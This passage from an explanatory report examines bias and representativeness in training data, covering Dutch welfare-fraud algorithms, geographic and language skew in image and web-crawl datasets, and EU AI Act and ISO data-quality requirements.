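| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
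| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks worse for Dutch applicants in the third row and worse for non-Dutch applicants in the others. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, by the city's labels. When those shares differ, no model that makes false accusations can give both groups equal results in all four rows.

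Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical because it requires knowing the correct answer only for the people the model flagged. The measure in the last row requires knowing it for everyone else too, and for them the city had only its caseworkers' judgement that nothing needed investigating.

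By the chosen measure, the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

### Reweighting, and the bias that came back reversed

The city then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between group and label, whereas importance weighting matches a sample to a population. Suppose the data hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. The four combinations of nationality and label then contain either 40 or 60 applicants. Weighting each applicant by 1.25 in the smaller combinations and by 0.83 in the larger ones gives every combination a total weight of about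 50. Using nationality, or a feature that stands in for it, to predict who is worth investigating then no longer improves the model's predictions on the weighted data.

Reweighting aims to remove the recorded difference between the groups, whether it reflects real behaviour or past suspicion. It almost eliminated the gap by nationality on the test applications. However, parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap.

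In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, which flagged more people than before. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city had set the threshold too low, which is plausible because more than half of the cases in the training data were positive. A higher threshold would have fixed that, but the model now also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of both earlier biases.

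Some of this reversal may be chance. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.6. Such an uncertain gap would fit the city's evaluation, which, according to openresearch.amsterdam, found the bias analysis inconclusive.

The evaluation also concluded that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but Lighthouse Reports found hardly any improvement. It notes that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing current to compare it with.

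### The decision to stop, and what critics said

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and improve the model.

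In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the experiment. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age from the model but continued the experiment. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, objected that treating nationalities equally could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

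Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that when the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own test had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Simple rules written by people can discriminate too. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines rules that the Dutch student-grants agency used from 2012 to 2023 and that contributed to indirect discrimination.

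### Which measures could have given warning

Counting people by age would have revealed that Rotterdam's training data underrepresented people under 27. Their log ratio is ln(52/880), or −2.8, which is lower than for Welsh in the voice recordings. But no diversity index calculated from the records can detect selective labels. If a training set has 1,000 people from each of two groups, its evenness is 1 whether the city chose them at random or because of tips. Cramér's V would show a link between group and label, but not whether the link came from the groups' behaviour or the investigators' choices.

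In a more thorough comparison, Rotterdam's project team checked 436 features of the investigated people against those of all recipients and found statistically significant differences in 327. Only 33 of these differences were medium-sized and none was large, so the team considered it more realistic to use the investigated people as a stand-in for everyone. This was falsely reassuring because the team had compared people's records but not how those records relate to cheating. The medium-sized differences might also have caused concern, since many involved Dutch language skills or how much contact people had with the city.

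The labels were a better warning, because 50% to 60% of the people in the early training data had broken the rules, compared with 10% to 25% in earlier random samples. The team knew this and explained that the rate was higher because a tip or some other signal had prompted nearly all investigations. The gap shows that the sample was selective, but only separate rates for each group could reveal whether selection had made some groups look worse than others.

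Recording why each investigation began would therefore be an easy safeguard. An auditor could then compare the groups' offence rates in random checks, and separately in investigations prompted by tips. If women had a higher rate than men only in the investigations prompted by tips, the model should not treat being a woman as a risk factor.

### What random checks cost

Investigating people at random avoids the selection problem because the choice doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. It also shows how many offenders a model misses, which investigating only people with high risk scores can't do.

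Rotterdam's report gives a rough idea of what random investigations would cost. In an earlier round of 771 random investigations, the city ended a benefit or reclaimed money in 24.3% of cases. Themed checks ended benefits more often, but their combined rates were only slightly higher, at 27.2% for men living alone and 25.0% for women living in someone else's household. The city expected 3,000 investigations based on the model to bring in an extra €2 million a year, or about €670 each. By that estimate, the city would give up roughly €400,000 a year if it made 600 of them random.

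Measuring differences between groups precisely might require more random investigations than a city wants to carry out. If about a quarter of each group have broken the rules, the city needs around 1,200 random investigations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, and around 300 per group for a difference of 10 points. A simple random sample of 600 people in Rotterdam would include only about 42 people under 27, so the city would have to sample small groups more heavily. Staff time is also limited. The project team asked for at least 300 investigations in the 2017 trial and got about 250.

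The ethical problem with random checks may be harder to accept. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and in Rotterdam they searched one mother's laundry and counted her toothbrushes. The city's random samples selected people regardless of their behaviour, and about 70% to 75% of those checked neither lost a benefit nor had to repay money.

One argument for random checks is that selection implies no suspicion and every recipient has the same chance of being chosen, whereas tips and risk scores can lead investigators to the same people repeatedly. But the burden still falls only on people poor enough to need welfare. A small sample with light checks and no penalties would be easier to defend, and Amsterdam's first rechecks carried no consequences for applicants. However, a review of documents may miss what a home visit would uncover.

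Random selection doesn't make investigators impartial. They may treat the same mistake as fraud by one person and an oversight by another. Rotterdam didn't tell its investigators who had a high risk score, but they could still hear a person's accent in an interview.

Researchers have looked for substitutes that use existing decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officials, since a strict official may investigate someone a lenient one would pass over. De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. The first method provides little information about people whom no official would investigate, and the second depends on the experts being right when they agree.

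## Web-scale training data: missing countries and languages

Rotterdam trained its model on data about 12,707 people, whereas the models behind chatbots and image search learn from billions of web pages and photographs. A larger sample doesn't by itself correct a skewed survey average, but a large network can learn separate rules for separate languages. To do so, it needs enough examples of each language, whatever their share of the total. If one page in a million is in Fijian, a crawl of 2 billion pages includes about 2,000 Fijian pages. A crawl a hundred times as large would include about 200,000, but it would still include none in a language that has no pages online.

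### Which countries the photographs came from

ImageNet and Open Images are collections of labelled photographs that many developers have used to train image classifiers. ImageNet had 14 million images in its 2011 release, and Open Images had about 9 million. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, used web addresses and surrounding text to work out which country each image came from. They managed this for about 2 million of the images in Open Images and a smaller proportion of those in ImageNet, so the shares are approximate:

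| | ImageNet | Open Images | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 32% | 4.3% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% | 18% |
| China | 1% | 1% | 19% |

For ImageNet, the log ratios of image share to population share are +2.3 for the United States, −2.1 for India and −2.9 for China.

Shankar and colleagues then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. In a wider test with web photographs from 15 countries, a model trained on Open Images gave consistently high confidence scores to American bridegrooms, but its scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other labels, the results were similar in every country.

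This is better evidence than the police face search could provide because the training data are public, although nobody retrained the models with more Indian weddings to confirm the cause. The problem may be worse than the test shows. The people in Hyderabad used web search to find pictures, and the researchers used a classifier to select the wider set, so the test probably left out pictures that no software recognised.

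### Household objects in rich and poor homes

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested object recognition across income levels as well as countries. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each family's monthly income. They ran the photographs through five commercial services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and one research model. Human annotators judged a system correct if any of its five best guesses matched the label.

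Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500, and all six systems were less accurate for the poorer homes. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Every system's top prediction for a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home was "food".

DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. Popular image datasets contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Dataset builders also usually collected pictures by searching for a list of English tags, which misses photographs tagged in other languages. Searching for the same word in English and Hindi returns visibly different pictures. Both causes are plausible, but the test could not establish them because only the research model had public training data.

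Part of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street files some objects by their use, so pots that keep food cool can appear under "refrigerators". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat filed under "bed". A system that answers "mat" has recognised the object, but the scoring could still count the answer as an error. *Culture Affordance Atlas* therefore labels each photograph with both the object ("straw mat") and its function ("object used for sleeping"). More training photographs from poor homes would not remove errors caused by the test's labels.

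### What an English filter removes

Later image models learned from image-text pairs, which are pictures with the text that accompanied them on the web. Developers often keep only the pairs with English text, which can remove far more pictures from some countries than from others, even if no one intends to exclude any country. Suppose 60% of the pairs come from Western countries, and English text accompanies 70% of the Western pairs but only 10% of the rest. Of every 100 pairs, the filter keeps 42 from Western countries and 4 from elsewhere, so the non-Western share drops from 40% to about 9%.

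*No Filter* (Pouget et al., 2024) found that filtering training data to English makes models worse on pictures from poorer and non-Western settings but raises their scores on standard benchmarks. A developer who chose training data by ImageNet score would therefore adopt the filter without noticing the harm. Training first on unfiltered data from around the world, then fine-tuning on English image-text pairs, improved results on the cultural tests without lowering the standard scores.

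### A hundred billion image-text pairs

Google researchers tested the effect of scale in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They trained models on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. Each model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so those with smaller collections went through the same pairs repeatedly. One test, based on Dollar Street, asked where a photograph came from after giving the model ten examples of each place. The largest model had these scores:

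| Pairs in the collection | ImageNet | Matching COCO images to captions | Dollar Street location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| 10 billion | 74.4 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| 100 billion | 75.1 | 57.5 | 46.3 |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs hardly changed the two standard scores but added 5.4 points on Dollar Street. The researchers attribute such gains to the larger collection's coverage of rare concepts. They also report gains for languages with little data.

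The full results make that explanation less certain. After 3 billion training pairs, the model using the largest collection already led on Dollar Street by 35.2 to 29.4. Neither training run had needed to repeat a pair by then, so both models had presumably learned from the same number of different pairs. The two smaller models also showed early leads, of 2.4 and 3.4 points. The sizes of the collections could not explain these leads, but chance or some other difference between the collections could.

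More training on the largest collection improved the largest model's results on Dollar Street's more varied set of homes, where its score rose from 35.2 after 3 billion pairs to 46.3 after 100 billion. Its ImageNet score also rose, from 66.0 to 75.1, and both scores rose by 1.7 points between 33 billion and 100 billion pairs. These figures don't show that more training helped with the varied homes much more than with standard images. Guessing where a photograph was taken is also a different skill from recognising the objects in it.

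The researchers also found that a common quality filter can reduce the range of cultures in a collection. The filter uses an existing model to score how well each text matches its picture, and discards pairs with low scores. If that model misclassifies an Indian bridegroom's clothes as armour, it may give a correct caption a low score, leaving fewer such pictures for training the next model.

### The languages of a web crawl

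Common Crawl is a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers have built many training sets from its archives, including Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has "always been biased towards English content".

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the crawl's pages with the world's speakers, and with the datasets that developers share on the website Hugging Face. The log ratios here compare pages with speakers:

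| Language | Speakers | Crawl pages | Log ratio | Volume of shared datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | +0.82 | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | −0.94 | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | −0.44 | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | −1.77 | 0.2% |
| French | 3.8% | 4.4% | +0.15 | 0.4% |
| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% | +0.74 | 0.5% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | +1.27 | 0.3% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | +1.32 | 3.1% |

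German and Japanese are even more overrepresented than English relative to their numbers of speakers. English makes up a larger share of the shared datasets than of the crawl, even without counting the 35% of the datasets' volume that mixes several languages. Spanish accounts for 6.8% of speakers and 4.4% of pages, but only 0.2% of the volume in single-language datasets.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages in the March 2026 crawl, with English at 41.1%. The list omits several large languages, but other counts give figures for Russian, Turkish and Persian. With these three added, the effective number of languages by Simpson's index (1/Σp²) is about 5.3, and English alone accounts for roughly 90% of Σp². The Shannon version, exp(H), is between 10 and 17, depending on how the remaining 15% of pages divides among languages.

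Neither number shows how unequally small languages are represented. Icelandic and Fijian each have about 350,000 speakers, but Icelandic has 0.038% of the pages and Fijian 0.0001%, a ratio of 380 to 1. Basque and Tamil each have 0.049%, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers.

The language shares are uncertain. Software identifies the language of each page, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set covering 109 languages, is part of an effort to improve such software. Counting websites instead of pages also changes the result. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in July, English had 40.6% of the crawl's pages but 49.6% of websites in a separate survey.

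The crawl may also be a skewed sample of the web. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an organisation that studies languages online, estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. If that is right, the crawl has twice the web's share of English and only about a quarter of its share of Chinese.

### Who wrote the pages

A language can have many pages in a training set that come from very few kinds of source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports how much state media appears in FineWeb2, a training set of non-English web pages. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 6.8% of the Khmer pages, mostly from outlets under government control. Russian and Chinese have far more state media pages in total, but the shares were only 1.0% and 0.2% because those languages have so much other text.

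A model could therefore learn a government's account of events more readily in Uyghur than in Chinese. A language diversity index can't detect this, because it counts pages regardless of who wrote them.

The amount of text per speaker also varies greatly. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 712 million words of Basque and 397 million of Kyrgyz after filtering, or about 950 words per Basque speaker and 80 per Kyrgyz speaker.

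### How well models handle each language

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models on translating English into 29 languages and back. Each model translated an English sentence into a language such as Fijian, then translated the result back into English in a separate request. Three smaller models compared the two English sentences and scored how much of the meaning was preserved. On a sample of 300 translations, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists, and agreement was just as good for languages with little data.

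Every language had the same source sentences, so the scores are comparable across languages. On the harder half of the sentences, the averages over all models, on a scale from 0 to 1, include:

| Language | Share of crawl pages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
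| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

The gap is smaller in newer models. For the ten languages with the weakest presence in training data, the average rose from 0.33 among the oldest models in the test to 0.51 among the newest. For the best-supported languages, it rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.49 to 0.34, about 30%. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on those ten languages, and developers have released newer models since the test came out in August 2026.

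Some of the narrowing was inevitable, because scores for the large languages had little room to rise. But the increase from 0.33 to 0.51 is a real improvement. The newer models may have had more text in these languages, but larger networks and better training methods could have the same effect. Even turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

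### How one language helps another

A model can use what it learned in one language to do better in another, which researchers call transfer. The same network processes every language, so it saves capacity by representing a shared idea once. Translated pages, names, numbers and borrowed words help link the languages. As a result, sentences with the same meaning in different languages tend to get similar embeddings. A model that has learned from English text how vaccines work can answer a question about them in Icelandic once it connects the Icelandic words to the same ideas. It needs Icelandic text mainly to learn the vocabulary and grammar, and much less to learn about vaccines.

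This resembles Alloula and colleagues' explanation for X-rays, where groups with similar embeddings needed fewer examples of their own. In the formula they tested, the term for examples from all groups would represent transfer. The term for a group's own examples, σ² × n_g^(−p), would depend on the amount of text in the language itself, and σ would be smaller if the language resembles one the model already knows. Suppose two languages have 10,000 pages each and p is 0.5, so n_g^(−p) is 0.01. If σ² is 10 for one language and 40 for the other, the term for its own examples is 10% for the first and 40% for the second.

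Across the 29 languages, the amount of text in the crawl predicts errors well. The average translation score has a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of the crawl. The relationship also holds among the Indo-European languages alone and among the others, so it isn't just a difference between language families.

For a single language, the prediction can still be far off. On a line drawn through German and Fijian, the score rises by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in share of pages. Maltese should therefore score about 0.47, but it scores 0.74. Guarani and Quechua have ten times Fijian's share of pages but score almost the same as Fijian.

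Burkert and colleagues attribute the Maltese result more to institutions than to transfer from other languages. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, so many professionally translated documents are available in it. Transfer may also have helped, because Maltese shares much of its vocabulary with Italian and much of its grammar with Arabic, but nobody has separated the two effects.

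The correlation between the amount of web text and translation quality doesn't prove that more text causes better translation. Languages with many pages usually also have richer speakers, more dictionaries and more attention from AI companies. Burkert and colleagues note that every major lab gives the best-supported languages extra training and testing.

### Has scale solved the problem?

One reason for optimism is that the best models now preserve meaning in the ten weakest languages far better than the earliest models in the test did, even though the web is still not evenly multilingual. If transfer between languages keeps improving, a model may need only enough text in a language to learn its words and grammar, which is much less than English has.

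Critics can reply that common tests miss many of the problems. Many multilingual benchmarks consist of English questions translated into other languages, so a model can often answer them with knowledge it learned in English. The translation test has a similar limit, because its sentences start and end in English and refer mostly to English-speaking cultures. It measures whether a model can express those ideas in Fijian, but not whether it knows anything about Fiji. Transfer cannot supply facts or customs that people have recorded only in a language the model has barely learned, and English text about weddings cannot replace pictures of what a bridegroom in Hyderabad wears.

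Burkert and colleagues also included a grammar test built around features that English lacks. Linguists chose sentences for it that other models had already gotten wrong. More than half of the models scored no better than chance, and the best reached only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On more ordinary errors, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. The test therefore shows that fluent models can miss difficult errors, but it doesn't show that they lack basic grammar.

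The choice of languages is a more serious limitation. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard. This excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. The software that counts the crawl's languages recognises only about 160 of the roughly 7,000 spoken, so most languages are absent from both the counts and the translation scores, as Tamil was from the voice recordings.

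Scale and transfer have clearly reduced the problem for languages with a written standard and some presence online, though a model that scores 0.74 still loses a good deal of meaning. There is no comparable evidence of improvement for the thousands of languages that the tests don't cover.

### What undisclosed training data prevents outsiders from measuring

The companies that make the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so researchers use Common Crawl as a substitute. It may be a poor substitute, because a company can filter out most of a language's pages, use the remaining ones several times, buy books or have another model write new text. Burkert and colleagues report that some labs exclude all data in certain languages while others invest in those languages. Quechua, which makes up 0.001% of crawl pages, could therefore have no training text in one model and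 a large collection in another.

Without the training data, outsiders can't calculate a model's effective number of languages, compare each language's share with its speakers or look for gaps in coverage. They can measure a low score in Quechua, but they can't tell whether the model had too little text, whether a filter removed the best of it or whether transfer from other languages failed. The remedy depends on the cause, since more text would help in the first case and a different filter in the second.

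Outsiders also can't check whether a model was trained on the test questions, which would inflate its score. Burkert and colleagues therefore keep their sentences private, but they still have to send them to the companies whose models they test.

*Apertus* (2025) explains how the developers of an open model selected its training text. For languages other than English, the model uses FineWeb2, in which Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents, Chinese 12.7% and German 9.4%. For 20 large languages, the developers kept only the 10% or 33% of documents with the highest quality scores. They sampled all other languages at random, so a quality filter at this stage could not discard unusual Basque or Kyrgyz pages. An auditor can examine that choice and test alternatives, but for most commercial models nobody outside the company knows what the developers chose.

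## Legal and technical standards for representative data

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train their general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots. Its rules on training data quality apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses who is eligible for public benefits, so the rules would probably cover a model like Rotterdam's.

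### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train a model, compare versions of it during development (validation) and test the result. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires all these data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must suit the system's purpose and the people on whom customers will use it. They must also take account of the place and setting of use, so a developer can't assume that data from Spanish hospitals will suit a product sold in Finland.

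Developers must also record where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. They must look for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and act on any they find. They must also identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

Some of these duties address failures in the earlier cases. Writing down the assumption that medical costs measure illness might have exposed the flaw in the American patient-care program. The duty to look for bias applies especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they did in Rotterdam.

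But Article 10 contains no numbers and does not define "sufficiently representative". The phrase could mean what Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call reflection (matching the population's proportions) or coverage (including every relevant group). As the blood-marker example showed, reflection alone doesn't protect a small group. According to the Act's own explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, the aim is for systems to work safely and not become a source of discrimination. Coverage serves that aim better, though a court could interpret the phrase differently.

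Developers may meet the requirements by combining datasets, which is sensible because one hospital or employer rarely has enough data on everyone. But combining sources can also introduce a shortcut, as PadChest's two scanners did, and checking each group's share of the data would not reveal it.

### Sensitive data and privacy law

To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer must know or estimate people's ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other "special categories", with limited exceptions. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines this conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

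Explicit consent is one exception to the ban on processing special categories of personal data, but it works poorly in hiring. Applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer, and those who do refuse may differ from those who consent. Sex and age are not special categories, so developers can check for bias on either under the ordinary privacy rules.

The AI Act originally dealt with the clash in Article 10(5), which let providers (the companies that develop high-risk systems) use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph in July 2026 and added Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's reason is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, or in systems outside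 the high-risk list.

The conditions are the same as in the old paragraph. The processing must be strictly necessary. The first test in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Organisations must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

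The first test is open to dispute. A developer could write artificial job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the scores change. This would reveal a direct response to names, but not a penalty for part-time work or for attending a school whose students are mainly from one ethnic group, unless the developer already suspected such a penalty and included those details in the applications. Real data would therefore often be necessary, though a regulator might disagree.

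A developer who deletes the data and later retrains the system needs a new check and may have to collect the data again. Article 4a removes a legal obstacle to using the data, but it does not require anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so the data may not exist.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

Article 10 was due to apply to hiring and most other high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed this. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the 2027 date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring.

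The European Union's reasons for the changes include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The permission to use sensitive data takes effect before the high-risk rules, so that providers can look for bias while preparing for them.

### The measures in ISO/IEC 5259-2

The most relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 5259-2, which ISO and IEC published in 2024 and Europe adopted as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines the target population as the population a project wants to draw conclusions about. It lets each organisation choose its measures and set its acceptance criteria, which can be numbers or descriptions, so a company could follow the standard with a criterion such as "adequate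 for the intended users".

ISO sells the standard, and the free preview ends before the formulas for balance, diversity and representativeness. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, list the measures by name and explain that most of them are ratios:

X = A / B

A is the number of items that meet a requirement, and B is the number it applies to. If a table should have 1,000 values and 50 are empty, its value completeness is 950/1,000 = 0.95.

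The difficulty is in deciding what counts towards A. Jung and colleagues therefore sort the measures by what they need besides the data. Some need nothing, others need a reference dataset or a parameter such as a permitted range, and the rest need an expert's judgement. For the characteristics that concern groups, the result is:

| Characteristic | Needs only the data | Needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
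| Balance | Brightness, resolution, images per category, three measures of the boxes drawn around objects | – |
| Diversity | Label richness, relative label abundance | Component richness, category size diversity |
| Representativeness | – | Representativeness ratio |

Software can calculate the measures in the first column without data on the target population, so they can't show whether a dataset suits its users. The balance measures apply to images and wouldn't help with a table of job applications. Ecologists use "richness" for the number of kinds and "relative abundance" for the share of each, but here the terms apply to labels, so a dataset could score well on both even if it included no women.

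The only measure of representativeness needs an expert because, according to *Data Quality Assessment* (2024), nobody can assess representativeness before defining the reference data. The paper adds that summary statistics about the population are often enough, so a developer may need only census tables, not individual records.

The standard's terms can also be measured with different formulas. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), on data collection for cars, describes diversity as the degree to which samples differ in their features and suggests measuring it with the Vendi Score. A company that counted labels and a company that calculated a Vendi Score could both report "diversity", but their numbers would not be comparable.

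Jung and colleagues report that organisations hardly use the ISO measures because the standards don't explain how to implement them. They wrote software for 20 of the measures, which cover accuracy, completeness, consistency and how up to date the data are, but not balance, diversity or representativeness.

One of them, "distribution of data values", could still help. It is 1 minus the distance between a column's distribution and a reference distribution, so a developer could use the target population as the reference. In a test on 1,000 hospital records, the researchers learned the reference from four fifths of the table and scored the remaining fifth. The average score was 0.88, so a rule requiring at least 0.9 would have rejected this sample even though it was drawn at random from the same table. Small samples differ from their source by chance, especially in columns with many possible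 values.

### The European standards still in development

Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system meeting it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. ISO/IEC 5259-2 does not get this status merely because Europe has adopted it.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing two standards on training data for the AI Act. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the first, prEN 18284, will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The second, prEN 18283, will set requirements for measuring and treating bias. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* covers bias from the algorithm's design as well as from the data.

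Work on the dataset standard began in September 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*. According to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, both standards were still in development in July 2026, although EN 18286, a standard on quality management for the AI Act, had been published.

### A hiring system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for train repair jobs. To train the software, a railway gives the company 10,000 past applications. Women sent 2,000 of them, and 600 of all the applicants got the job. The applications have no empty fields.

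Value completeness is therefore a perfect 1. Label richness is 2 (hired and not hired), and the relative abundances are 6% and 94%. All three measures would be the same if the railway had replaced every application from a woman with one from a man who had the same result. People missing from the data don't lower value completeness, because they have no row in the table.

To compare the applications with a population, the company first has to choose one. This table uses total variation as the distance for the distribution score:

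| Reference population | Share of women | Representation ratio for women | Distribution score for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent applicants | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qualified people in the region | 30% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| All adults of working age | 50% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The same dataset can be perfectly or poorly representative, depending on which row it is compared with. Article 10 refers to the people on whom the system is "intended to be used", which favours recent applicants. But the railway's advertisements or reputation may have discouraged women from applying. If the railway plans a recruitment campaign, the second row is a better guide, because a successful campaign would change the mix of applicants. The third row includes many people who couldn't repair a train, though it might suit a job that needs no training.

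The minimum group size is equally unsettled. Suppose 30 of the applications came from women aged 55 and over, and two of these women got the job. Thirty meets the survey researchers' rule of thumb of 20 to 50 examples per group, but a model can't learn from two successful applicants what a good application from this group looks like.

Testing requires still more people. To estimate the share of suitable older women whom the software rejects, to within 10 percentage points, the company would need a sample of about 96. If one applicant in 15 is suitable, that means about 1,440 applications from older women. At the current rate, the railway would need 480,000 applications in total to receive that many, so the company would have to look for older women elsewhere or accept a much rougher estimate.

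Somebody must also decide which groups to examine. The railway recorded sex and age but not ethnicity or disability. The company could use Article 4a to process data on ethnicity and disability, but it would first have to ask people for it, and past applicants may not answer.

The company must also judge what the label measures. "Hired" records a manager's choice, and the railway knows how well someone repairs trains only if it employed them. A model trained on these applications would learn whom managers preferred. Article 10 requires the company to write down what it assumes the label measures, but the company could not use measures of balance or diversity to check whether that assumption is right. If it later sold the software to a railway in another country, the applicants, qualifications and managers would all differ, and it would have to answer these questions again.

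### How medicine handles the same problem

Medical regulators also let developers set most of the numerical thresholds. In draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers describe the make-up of their training and test data, explain how the data represent the intended patients, and report performance for subgroups such as age, sex and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft sets no minimum share for any group.

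STANDING Together, an international project on health data, focuses on disclosure. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents its 29 recommendations. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and the final wording came from several rounds of voting. One set is for those who compile datasets, who should document who is included, who is missing and what the data's limitations are. The other is for developers, who should identify in advance the groups a system might harm and test how it performs for them. The project treats every dataset as limited, so developers can follow the recommendations with imperfect data as long as the limits are public.

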